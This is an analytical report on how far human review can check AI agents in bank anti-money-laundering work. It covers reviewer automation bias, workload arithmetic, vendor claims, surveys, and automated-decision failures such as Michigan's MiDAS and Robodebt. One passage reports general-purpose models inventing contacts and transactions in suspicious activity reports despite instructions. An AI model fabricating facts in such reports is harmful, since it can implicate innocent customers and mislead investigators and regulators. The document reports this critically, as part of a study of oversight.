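This reply accepts much of Green's evidence. The remaining disagreement is over whether a firm can improve human review enough to justify relying on it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* casts doubt on this, noting that people sometimes introduce errors into accurate AI output. A useful test would therefore count the correct recommendations that reviewers make wrong as well as the wrong ones they stop.

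### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has some of the best support. Besides their own results, Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing healthier meals in which people who decided first performed better when the AI was wrong. But the wrong answer still influenced people once they saw it. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that the human judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement. A bank could apply this by having an analyst record a judgement from the original documents before the system reveals the agents' recommendation. Each case would take longer because the analyst could no longer just approve a finished memo.

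IMDA's suggestion that reviewers give a written reason is harder to assess. The experiments by Agudo, Gaudeul and Hossain did not require one, so they give no estimate of how many more errors it would catch. A reviewer could also copy the reason from the agent's memo. A bank might get more from asking reviewers which original document supports the decision, because it could then check whether they had opened it.

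Evidence is mixed on whether it helps for the AI to explain itself. Vaccaro's 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. *Trusting the Tool* offers a possible reason for such differences. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. An explanation such as "the contract supports this payment" may only reassure the analyst, but a link to the relevant clause makes checking quicker.

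Warnings may also help. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias, although the participants were laypeople doing a simulated medical task. But in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who were told about possible discrimination did not follow the generic AI any less than the fair one.

#### Planted errors

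If people miss errors because errors are rare, a firm can make them more common by adding cases with known mistakes. Airports already use software that projects images of weapons into real luggage scans and tells the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on students searching for letters.

In one experiment, students found 68 per cent of the real targets when researchers planted no extra ones and 76 per cent when they did, without raising significantly more false alarms. The improvement seemed to come from the students' belief that targets were more common, not merely from the feedback after each planted target. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at letters resembling the targets researchers had planted most often, but did not inspect more letters.

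When the researchers planted only one of two kinds of target, students became no better at finding the other. A bank that planted files with mismatched names might therefore train its analysts to check names without making them any better at noticing forged contracts. It would need to plant varied errors and add new kinds as criminals changed their methods.

Planting enough errors to change people's expectations may also take a lot of reviewers' time. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. A bank with 30 wrong recommendations among 1,000 would have to add about 293 planted ones to reach 25 per cent. At four minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 20 extra hours a day. With far fewer planted errors, the bank could still measure how many errors its reviewers catch, even if the planting did not help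 them catch more.

#### A second reviewer

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search the same images reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. They warn that using two people may cost too much in practice.

Having a second reviewer check a random sample costs less and lets the bank estimate what share of wrong recommendations the first reviewer catches. Suppose the second reviewer investigates the sample from scratch, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, and finds 12 wrong recommendations. If the first reviewer had stopped 6 of them, the estimated catch rate is 50 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because errors that both reviewers missed are not counted.

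### The workload of reviewing 1,000 recommendations a day

Better review takes time, and people who receive too many requests may stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in one session. A bank can estimate its reviewers' workload before it decides what they should review.

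A hypothetical bank's agents make 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 3 per cent are wrong. Reviewers spend four minutes on each recommendation and catch half of the errors. Reviewing all of them takes about 67 hours, or more than eight full working days of staff time, and the reviewers still miss 15 of the 30 wrong recommendations.

The bank could instead review only the 100 recommendations it considers riskiest, which would take just under 7 hours. How many errors it misses then depends on how many of the 30 are among those 100.

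| | Staff hours | Errors reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 66.7 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Review 100, with a ranking no better than chance | 6.7 | 3 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Review 100 that contain 60% of the errors | 6.7 | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| Review 100 that contain all the errors | 6.7 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

With a fairly good ranking, the bank misses six more errors a day but saves 60 hours. It could spend some of that time on more careful review. Let s be the share of errors among the selected cases, c the catch rate when reviewers check everything, and c₁ the catch rate when they check only the selected cases. Selective review catches at least as many errors if

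s × c₁ ≥ c

If s is 0.6 and c is 0.5, reviewers would have to catch at least 83 per cent of the errors they see. The bank could give them 20 minutes per case and still need only 33 hours, half the original total. Of the cases they review, 18 per cent would contain an error instead of 3 per cent, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. The bank would have to test whether these changes are enough to reach 83 per cent.

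Reviewing only selected cases may also benefit honest customers. If reviewers wrongly reject 2 per cent of correct recommendations, they make about 19 such errors a day when they review everything, but would make only about 2 among the 100 selected cases.

The main weakness is the ranking. If it relies on facts that the agents supplied, it can fail just as a policy floor can when a field is false. It should reflect the possible loss as well as the chance of an error. Missing six more errors might be tolerable if they only delay a request for documents, but not if each releases 48,000 euros. The bank also cannot leave out cases where the law requires meaningful human intervention, such as closing an account.

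To check the ranking, the bank could investigate a random 30 of the other 900 recommendations each day. At 20 minutes each, this adds 10 hours and brings the total to about 43, still well below 67. If 12 errors remain among the 900 each day, the samples will contain about 8 errors over 20 working days. That is too few for a precise estimate, but a sudden rise to 20 or 30 would indicate that the riskiest cases were no longer reaching a person.

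## What deployed systems and surveys show

Experiments can measure how often agents and reviewers are wrong, but only a system in use is tested on a bank's full caseload and against criminals who adapt to its checks. Most published accounts of such systems come from their builders or sellers. These accounts are useful for learning which steps agents take and which stay with people, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the agents miss crimes or turn away honest customers.

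### A prototype for a Danish fintech

Axelsen and colleagues built their prototype in eight weeks with a Danish start-up that was applying for a licence to offer crypto-asset services. The start-up's developers and compliance officers took part in four rounds of building and evaluation. The data came from OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, not from the start-up's own customers. The researchers' rules produced 3,055,724 alerts from 816,227 transactions in game-related collections. There were more alerts than transactions because each trade has a buyer and a seller and can match several rules. Only 4.5 per cent of the transactions looked suspicious.

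The work passes through the system as follows.

1. Ordinary rules score each transaction and each wallet, the account in which a user holds crypto-assets.

2. A coordinating agent receives the alerts and passes them to an investigation agent, which considers the scores together with stored results from earlier cases.

3. The system assembles a case file and drafts a report for the authorities.

4. Permissions, rules and thresholds limit what each agent may do, and exceptions go to another agent or to a person. The system logs every action with the agent's reason for it.

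In one case, two wallets had traded back and forth for 30 days in amounts of about $60 to $65, below the threshold for identity checks. The system gave the case a risk score of 70 and flagged it as possible wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or an accomplice to fake demand. It then produced a report and labeled it ready for submission.

#### The 98 per cent saving

The prototype drafts a report in under a minute. An industry benchmark puts an analyst's time at 1.98 hours per report, and from this Axelsen and colleagues estimate that the system could save more than 98 per cent of the effort, even with human oversight. That would leave at most about 2.4 minutes per report. If the agents took one minute, a person would have about 1.4 minutes to check a report that might lead to a criminal investigation. The benchmark also covers only the last steps of compliance work, roughly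 a third of the total effort, so the saving on the whole process could not be much more than a third.

The researchers also imagine a gaming company with 20 employees and 450,000 alerts a year. At two hours per alert, it would need more than 480 compliance staff. With the agents, it might need six to eight and pay about 600 dollars a year for the language model. This comparison exaggerates the manual workload, because two hours is the benchmark for a finished report and most alerts never lead to one. It also implies very little human review, since eight people each working the same hours as one of the 480 would have two minutes per alert.

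Such a company would let the agents choose which alerts its staff saw, so the escalation threshold would matter more than drafting speed. When Axelsen and colleagues applied a general threshold, the prototype escalated few cases. They expect firms to keep discussing the right setting with regulators.

The prototype was not tested in a large working operation, and no regulator had formally accepted it. Compliance stakeholders reviewed sample cases and compared the reports with the Danish authorities' template for a good report. They found the reports meaningful and actionable, but a well-written report can still implicate the wrong customer, and the evaluation did not measure the accuracy of the rules that raised the alerts.

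#### Unnecessary hand-offs

Axelsen and colleagues conclude that such systems can "collapse unnecessary handoffs". They criticise the "three lines of defence", a common arrangement in which business staff manage risks, a compliance department oversees them and internal auditors check both. They think its separate human roles add cost without reducing risk much. They also say the AI system itself prevents conflicts of interest, which might allow a smaller compliance department.

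This conflicts with the case for separation of duties only for some hand-offs. If one analyst exports a list of payments so that another can paste it into a report, software can do both jobs and the bank loses nothing. But when an investigator passes a recommendation to a compliance officer, the officer can refuse it, so removing that step removes a control. The prototype does not show which of a bank's hand-offs are unnecessary, because the researchers did not compare processes with more and fewer hand-offs.

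The point about conflicts of interest is also only partly right. An agent has no bonus that depends on keeping a rich customer, but the person who sets its thresholds may have a budget to meet. Axelsen and colleagues themselves consider it unrealistic to replace human oversight entirely, and they want further research on long chains of agents, where errors can compound.

### Co-Investigator AI

The developers of Co-Investigator AI first asked general-purpose models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, to write suspicious activity reports directly from case data. According to Naik and colleagues, the drafts were coherent in simple cases, but in cases with several suspects or overlapping crimes, the models invented contacts and transactions even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

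The developers therefore divided the work.

1. Software turns the bank's records into structured summaries, and a privacy layer masks sensitive details before any outside model sees them.

2. A detection agent extracts warning signs and uses conventional statistical models to rank the likely crimes.

3. The planning agent starts the specialists that the case needs. One looks for unusually fast or large payments, for example, and others examine risky countries, changes of location or patterns in customer disputes. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists.

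4. A writing agent drafts the report.

5. A checking agent compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the original data. It also looks for risks that the specialists found but the draft omits.

6. An investigator edits the draft. The developers deliberately avoided what they call an "approve-and-go" approach.

Unlike the verification agent in the furniture maker's case, the checking agent can look at the original records as well as the other agents' work, so it should easily catch a wrong amount. Its check on the interpretation is less independent because it compares the draft with the specialist agents' conclusions. It also consults reports that investigators have already approved, so a mistake the firm has often made may look normal. Naik and colleagues do not report how many errors the agent catches.

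Editing a draft takes more attention than clicking "approve", and it leaves a record of what the investigator changed. But an investigator who improves the wording may still overlook a missing document.

#### How a rating became a time saving

Six experienced investigators from a global fintech company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. Naik and colleagues report that the system saves investigators about 61 per cent of their time, but that figure is the average efficiency rating, 3.06, divided by 5, and nobody timed the investigators.

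On this method, even the worst possible rating would count as a saving of 20 per cent. If the lowest rating counted as zero and the highest as 100, the result would be

(3.06 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 51.5 per cent

This is close to the middle of the scale and is still an opinion about usefulness. The same conversion turned an average rating of 5 for spotting unusual locations into "perfect accuracy". Naik and colleagues also thank an investigations team for helping shape the system, so the raters may have had an interest in its success. The ratings suggest investigators found the drafts fairly useful, particularly for spotting unusual patterns in an account.

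### What banks say about their own agents

The clearest public statement from a bank comes from Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer and former head of compliance, who told McKinsey that AI supports the bank's work, "but all judgments remain with our team". The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, an agency report on McKinsey's research from October 2026, quotes the remark.

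Deutsche Bank is developing a compliance agent called Aggie with the Berlin company Kodex AI, according to the German trade article *Fintech Agenten*. The bank wants Aggie to interpret policies faster and draft guidance for staff on how to follow them, and the agent does not investigate customers.

McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* (2025) describes an unnamed bank's four-week pilot of a tool that extracts information for customer checks. More than 50 analysts used the tool. The bank had broken its policy into over 50 questions and 300 smaller tasks. The tool is closer to a single retrieval agent than to a team of agents.

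The table adds Bank of Singapore, whose agents draft memos on the source of customers' wealth.

| Bank | What the software does | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Commerzbank | Supports the compliance team's work | All judgements |
| Deutsche Bank | Interprets policies and drafts guidance (in development) | Approval of drafts and formal responsibility for compliance |
| Bank of Singapore | Extracts figures, drafts a memo and checks it | Validation and approval of the memo |
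| Unnamed bank in McKinsey's article | Extracts information for customer checks | Analysts use the results |

In all four cases, the software retrieves information or makes recommendations. None of the accounts describes an agent that releases a payment or refuses a customer on its own. *Fintech Agenten* claims that fully autonomous financial agents do not exist.

Promises about human oversight can mean different things. If "all judgments" stay with a team, someone should be deciding every case. "Formal responsibility" can stay with a person who never opens the file, as when a compliance officer answers for alerts that agents have closed. A bank could make either promise and still have reviewers who accept nearly everything the agents recommend.

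McKinsey's 2025 article recommends leaving much less to people. It describes "squads" of agents, each with one that checks the others' work. People would handle only the most complex cases, typically under 15 to 20 per cent of the total, and one employee could supervise 20 or more agents. If a bank handled 1,000 alerts this way, at least 800 would end without individual review by a person. The agents would therefore have the power to route and close cases, even if employees decided every case sent to them. McKinsey proposes checking samples of the agents' output. How safe this is depends on how many of the unsampled cases involve crimes.

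#### How often staff approve

The descriptions of these four banks don't include figures on how often staff approve, change or reject an agent's proposals, though a bank's own records could show this. Figures from programming, where people also approve agents' actions, would only partly fill the gap. A programmer can often test a change and undo it, but an analyst who approves a payment to a front company may not recover the money or even learn of the mistake.

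Even if approval rates were published, they would need careful interpretation. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan argues that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. A bank whose staff approve 99 per cent of requests should therefore find out why the approval step exists before removing it.

Pan also asked a senior leader at a global bank whether an agent's authority could change in real time as conditions changed. The leader said the question was difficult and needed more analysis. A bank may want this ability during an attack, for example to stop all releases to new payees for an afternoon.

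### McKinsey's figures

McKinsey sells AI projects to banks, and many of its figures come from its own clients. These figures are among the most detailed published, but McKinsey benefits when other banks find them attractive. The Tribune reports that banks cut human processing time in payment investigations by more than 40 per cent. A 40 per cent cut would let the same staff handle about 1.7 times as many cases.

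McKinsey also compared agents' and analysts' reports with a checklist and found the agents' reports more complete. Each claim in the agents' reports linked to its source, which should make review quicker. A checklist is less useful for finding mistakes, because it can show that a report has a section on the supplier but not that the section describes the right company.

McKinsey has lowered its claims about productivity. Its 2025 article gives gains of 200 to 2,000 per cent. By October 2026, projects involving the firm had roughly doubled productivity, a gain of 100 per cent, with equal or better quality, according to *McKinsey*, an article on the Vietnamese business site CafeF. These results come mainly from European banks in 2025 and 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, because the earlier range may have included gains McKinsey thought possible as well as those it had seen. The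 lower figure is still the safer one for a bank planning its staffing.

#### Where the time goes in customer checks

McKinsey estimates a 30 to 70 per cent reduction in average handling time for customer checks. CafeF points out that this figure does not measure reductions in staff or in the time customers wait.

| Stage | Share of handling time |
|---|---|
| Due diligence | 30% |
| Preparing and collecting data | 25% |
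| Opening the file | 15% |
| Assessing the risk | 15% |
| Reporting and approval | 15% |

Opening files, collecting data, reporting and approval take up 55 per cent of the time. Even if agents did all of this instantly, the bank would still have to cut the time people spend on due diligence and risk assessment by a third to reach a 70 per cent reduction. A bank can reach the lower end of the range by automating clerical work, but the upper end requires agents to take over some of the judgement.

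The agents were better at tasks that a person can verify against data than at tasks that require judgement, such as deciding whether behaviour was plausible, whether information about a customer's wealth was consistent, or whether a negative news story concerned the right person. In the furniture maker's case, linking a news story to the wrong person could turn an honest supplier into a suspect.

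#### Repeated runs

An agent may give a different answer when it handles the same case again. In published evaluations, repeated runs agreed 72 to 100 per cent of the time, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. With an agent at the low end of that range, the bank might release or hold the furniture maker's payment depending on which run it used.

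One bank ran ten evaluations of its customer onboarding process and set minimums of 80 per cent for accuracy and 70 per cent for consistency. An agent that just met the accuracy minimum would be wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. That error rate may be acceptable if analysts correct the agent's drafts, but it would be very poor for an agent that could refuse customers.

Consistency tests cost little because the bank does not need to know the right answers, but without those answers the tests cannot measure accuracy. A bank could escalate a case when runs disagree, just as split votes triggered escalation in Joshi and Rudow's experiment. If a second run changed the answer in 28 per cent of 1,000 cases, the bank would have to pay for both runs and for 280 extra reviews.

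McKinsey also expects that banks may need to dedicate 30 to 50 per cent of the agents in a network to quality assurance and to keeping decisions traceable. This estimate doesn't show whether such checking works.

#### What human oversight costs

Pan cites McKinsey's estimate that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of variable running cost. The estimate comes from a customer-service task and, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026), does not measure spending across a bank. Compliance cases may need more review than customer-service requests, or may use more computing because agents read more documents.

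According to The Tribune, McKinsey believes banks could cut such costs by more than half by using cheaper models for simple tasks, removing duplicated work, passing less data between agents, and checking samples instead of every output. In the customer-service example, even a free language model would not halve the total, so most of the saving would have to come from less human review. McKinsey acknowledges that checking regulated work less often is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

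One error can cancel the saving. Suppose an investigation takes two hours and an analyst costs 50 euros an hour. Cutting that time by 40 per cent saves 40 euros per case, or 40,000 euros over 1,000 cases. If the new process wrongly releases one more payment than the old one did, and that payment is 48,000 euros, the loss is larger than the saving. The bank may not notice this in its accounts if the victim bears the loss.

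#### Savings and profits

Other figures suggest that faster work does not always lower costs. McKinsey studied 52 uses of agents in banking and found that the investment paid for itself in about ten months on average. But in McKinsey's 2026 survey on AI, 80 per cent of respondents reported gains in individual productivity and only 6 per cent attributed a significant share of their company's earnings to AI, according to The Tribune's *AI could reshape banking economics as early adopters see nearly 3x returns*.

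The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 companies and found that 37 per cent had aimed to cut costs by 11 to 20 per cent with AI. Nearly 40 per cent of those that measured the result had saved 10 per cent or less, according to FinTech Global's *Why agentic AI is the next frontier in AML* (2026). The survey was not limited to compliance, but it gives a bank reason to doubt a forecast based only on minutes saved per case.

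The boldest claims come with the least detail. Oliver Wyman's *Reimagining Compliance With Agentic AI* says automating up to 70 per cent of manual work can make risk detection as much as four times more accurate. The firm also advises banks on such projects. To test the claim, a bank would need to know how accuracy was defined and how often the old process had been wrong.

### Surveys of compliance staff

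Surveys can reach many more firms than a case study, but their figures for adoption vary widely.

Moody's *Human in the loop* reports that just over half of the 600 risk and compliance professionals in a global study were using or trying out AI, up from 30 per cent in 2023. A survey by the compliance software company ComplyAdvantage, cited by FinTech Global, found a much higher figure. Chartis Research found a much lower one when it asked banks about AI in full operation. Fosdike (2026) gives a figure for agents in particular in *Agentic AI in financial services*, a blog post for the software company SymphonyAI.

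| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ComplyAdvantage | Using or evaluating AI for customer screening and payment monitoring | 99% |
| Moody’s | Using or trying out AI in risk and compliance | 53% |
| Fosdike | Financial firms actively adopting agents | 52% |
| Chartis Research | Banks with AI fully in operation for monitoring payments | Over 20% |

Much of the difference arises because the surveys used different questions. A bank that is still only looking into AI counts towards the 99 per cent but not the 20. The Chartis figure also includes older kinds of AI, which are the most widely used, so the share of banks with language-model agents in full operation for this task is probably lower. Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers of *An agentic bank?* to take banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition and no way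 to gauge the return.

Even an accurate adoption figure would not show what the agents are allowed to do. Firms count as adopters whether their agents draft memos or close alerts, but an agent that closes alerts has far more authority.

#### Opinions on human oversight

In the Moody's study, 42 per cent of respondents considered human oversight mandatory, and about 5 per cent were comfortable with AI working without human involvement. Moody's calls mandatory oversight the prevailing view, though less than a majority held it. Many respondents may accept something in between, such as agents that handle routine cases while staff monitor the results.

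About 84 per cent of respondents agreed that AI offers significant advantages, but only 30 per cent saw the benefits clearly in practice. That gap is consistent with Bain's finding that savings often fall short of targets. Moody's sells automated screening for compliance teams and promotes it on the same page as the survey results, so it gains if readers conclude that AI is valuable and that people should supervise it. The answers may still be accurate, and the low figure for benefits in practice does little to help Moody's sales.

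Caution also seems to depend on a person's job. KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* describes executives as eager to use agents, while compliance teams ask how to use them without putting the firm at risk. Fosdike reports that only 15 per cent of chief financial officers say they are ready to deploy agents, and that the main obstacles are concerns about governance, traceability and human oversight. KPMG and SymphonyAI both sell services marketed as helping with such problems.

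In a survey of compliance leaders published by the software company Hawk in *How agentic AI will transform financial crime compliance*, 42 per cent expected agents to reduce staff moderately over the next two to three years, and 10 per cent expected a large reduction. A third expected no significant change, and 10 per cent expected staff numbers to grow. If a bank cuts its team before measuring how many errors reviewers catch, the remaining staff will have less time per case and may catch fewer errors.

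Surveys of what professionals believe and plan cannot show whether human oversight works. A respondent who thinks oversight is essential may still approve a forged contract, just as people in the experiments often approved wrong recommendations.

### Missed crimes and wrongly refused customers

None of these studies, company reports or surveys contains an independently measured rate of missed crimes or wrongly refused customers, the two rates that matter most for deciding how much authority an agent should have. Agents that save 40 per cent of a bank's analysts' time could be finding more criminals than before or fewer.

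The old process is not a reliable baseline either. McKinsey's 2025 article cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects only about 2 per cent of global flows of criminal money. In Denmark, firms sent the authorities more than 80,000 reports in 2023, and fewer than half received any follow-up, according to Axelsen and colleagues. Most banks therefore never learn whether a report was right. McKinsey claims that agents' work is as good as analysts' or better, but the rate at which analysts miss crimes is unknown.

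Wrong refusals are even harder to find. If a bank accepts a criminal, later payments may reveal the mistake, but an honest applicant it refuses goes elsewhere and the bank sees nothing more. An agent that refuses too many people may appear to be doing well because the customers it accepts cause few problems.

Checking a random sample of closed alerts gives a bank some evidence of how many crimes it has missed, but finding none in the sample does not rule them out. If investigators check n cases and find no crimes, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean cases, as many as 1 per cent of closed alerts could still involve a crime, which is up to 1,000 alerts a year at a bank that closes 100,000.

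To compare agents with analysts fairly, a bank could assign alerts to them at random. An independent team would then investigate a sample of the alerts each group closed, without knowing which group had closed them. Suppose analysts missed crimes in 1 per cent of the alerts they closed, and agents in 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the team would need about 2,300 alerts from each group. At two hours per alert, this would take about 9,200 hours, or about a year's work for five people. The same team could reinvestigate a sample of refused applicants.

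A large bank could afford such a study, and a group of smaller banks could share one. The investigators could not work for the companies that sell the agents, and they would need sources that the agents had not used.

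## Cases in which systems judged and acted without clear limits

When an automated system harms enough people, a court, regulator or public inquiry may review its past decisions and count the wrong ones. Few firms have done this with their compliance agents, so these investigations are some of the best evidence of what happens when one system both judges people and acts against them. Three of the cases below concern a US state, the Australian government and a large bank. Those three systems applied fixed rules and did not use language-model agents, so the cases show how organisations hand authority to software, not how well an AI agent would reason.

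### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a preliminary ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how the system worked.

1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with the wages their employers had reported, and raised a flag when the two did not match.

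2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.

3. If no reply came in time, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. If the claimant did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from someone who said the mistake was not intentional.

4. It sent notices demanding the money back, with a penalty of two to four times the amount.

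5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it started to intercept tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

MiDAS thus proposed a finding, adopted it and acted on it without anyone else having to make a decision. No limit separated the finding from the penalty. The finding also depended on whether someone had intended to deceive the agency, which MiDAS could not assess.

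Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later an employee opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer, and admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

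Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the letters went to her old address. The state collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She said she had reported the wrong earnings by mistake, although she later admitted the alleged fraud in a settlement. An agency witness testified that an employee had made the findings against her. However, the system's log recorded them under "batch", the label for automatic changes, and showed the case moving through its last stages within seconds, outside office hours. A bank that wants to prove a person took part in a decision needs a log at least this detailed.

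#### How many findings were wrong

The state later reviewed its fraud findings in several rounds. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first result, that 93 per cent of the automatic findings examined by then were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported an interim count of 20,965 findings overturned out of 22,427. The final figure is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

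| Stage of the review | How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures are 85 and 44 per cent; the 93 per cent was an interim count. The difference suggests that involving a person roughly halved the errors, but this was not an experiment, and there are several other possible explanations.

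The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Staff involvement could also mean different things. According to the court, employees could make a finding by applying the same rules as MiDAS, which added almost nothing to the automated process. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-involved cases as including contact with the claimant. The lower error rate might therefore come from information gained through that contact rather than from the employee's judgement.

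In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. Its categories may also have changed, because it counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May but only 22,589 in August.

It is safer to conclude from the 44 per cent alone that a person's involvement was far from enough. The agency reversed about 9,900 findings even where an investigator had taken part.

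#### What an approver could have caught

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for reversals among the staff-involved cases reviewed by May 2017. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the agency had taken someone's wages for a whole quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. In another 15 per cent, staff managed to reach the claimant and learned something new.

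Human approval would have prevented some of the harm, depending on what the approver did. An employee who telephoned the claimant might have prevented the second kind of error. An employee who checked that MiDAS had divided the wages correctly would have approved the first kind, because MiDAS had correctly applied a wrong rule. To prevent that error, the employee would have had to check the weekly wage records, which employers often did not supply, or decline to allege fraud without them.

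The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner acting alone could have accepted a finding of fraud, but would have needed a manager's approval to reject it. This would probably have strengthened automation bias, since busy examiners could save time by agreeing. A bank should check its own approval screens for the same imbalance, for example where an analyst can accept an agent's recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it.

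CSG also wanted clearer questionnaires that warned people what would happen if they did not reply, but the agency left the warning out. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh, though that hesitation may have been protecting honest claimants.

#### The consequences

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, the Associated Press reported. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over property it had seized without due process, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

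Some legal claims failed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors. By then the lawsuit covered only four people. The state had offered them several procedural protections before it took away any benefits, and they had not shown that those procedures violated clearly established law.

Trained staff in Michigan have decided every fraud case since August 2015, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. The state also passed a law against finding fraud solely from discrepancies that a computer has identified.

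### Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar mistake on a national scale. Its Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records, and demanded repayment when it calculated that they had been overpaid. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, published its findings on the scheme in July 2023.

The main problem was income averaging. In a hypothetical case, a casual worker earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, or 2,000 a fortnight, and nothing in the second half. She claims benefits for the second half and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads the 26,000 dollars evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she received benefits. The system then calculates a debt she does not owe.

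Income averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same all year, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits between jobs. The commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking supervisor. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

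Before Robodebt, government staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to passages of the commission's report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Under the scheme, the government sent notices to 526,000 people, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, although counts differ between sources. Staff would have needed about 26 years to review that many files at the old rate. Because they could review only so many files, a bad rule could harm only so many people, and nobody replaced that limit when software took over the work. A bank could set such a limit deliberately, for instance by having the action gate stop all refusals once the day's number reached twice the usual level.

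The Robodebt scheme chose whom to pursue, judged that they owed money and began to recover it. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) points out that the commission found no meaningful human intervention in the online phase. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission's report also described the system as "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them. An AI agent would be less rigid. It might notice that a casual worker's income was uneven, but it might also treat two workers in the same circumstances differently.

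An official who asked for payslips before approving each debt would probably have stopped many of the false ones, but one who checked only the averages would have approved them. Neither would have been well placed to discover that the method was unlawful, which was a question for lawyers before the scheme began.

This may explain why none of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) requires a person to approve every automated decision. For automated decisions, the commission instead asked for a clear route to a review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It wanted proposals for new policies to include any legal advice on whether they needed a change in the law. It also recommended that the government generally not start or continue recovering a debt while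 someone is disputing it.

That last recommendation would also suit a bank. It separates judging from acting when the affected person supplies new information, and it takes no staff time in cases that nobody disputes. But it works only for people who know about the decision, and a customer whose payment a bank is holding on suspicion may not find out what there is to dispute.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

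The closest of these cases to compliance work involves unemployment benefits that Bank of America paid on prepaid cards for 12 US states. When cardholders reported that someone had taken money from their account, the bank had to investigate. Until late September 2020, its staff might compare the location of the withdrawal with the customer's home, check cash machine footage, or contact the customer.

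Claims surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many were false. Criminals who had obtained benefits also reported thefts that had not happened, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. Bank of America therefore had good reason to look for fraud.

The bank's solution was a filter with three indicators. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), from 28 September 2020, if a claim matched any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no theft had occurred, rejected the claim and froze the account. The customer could not withdraw benefits already in the account or receive new ones there. The bank relied solely on the filter for claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. It agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

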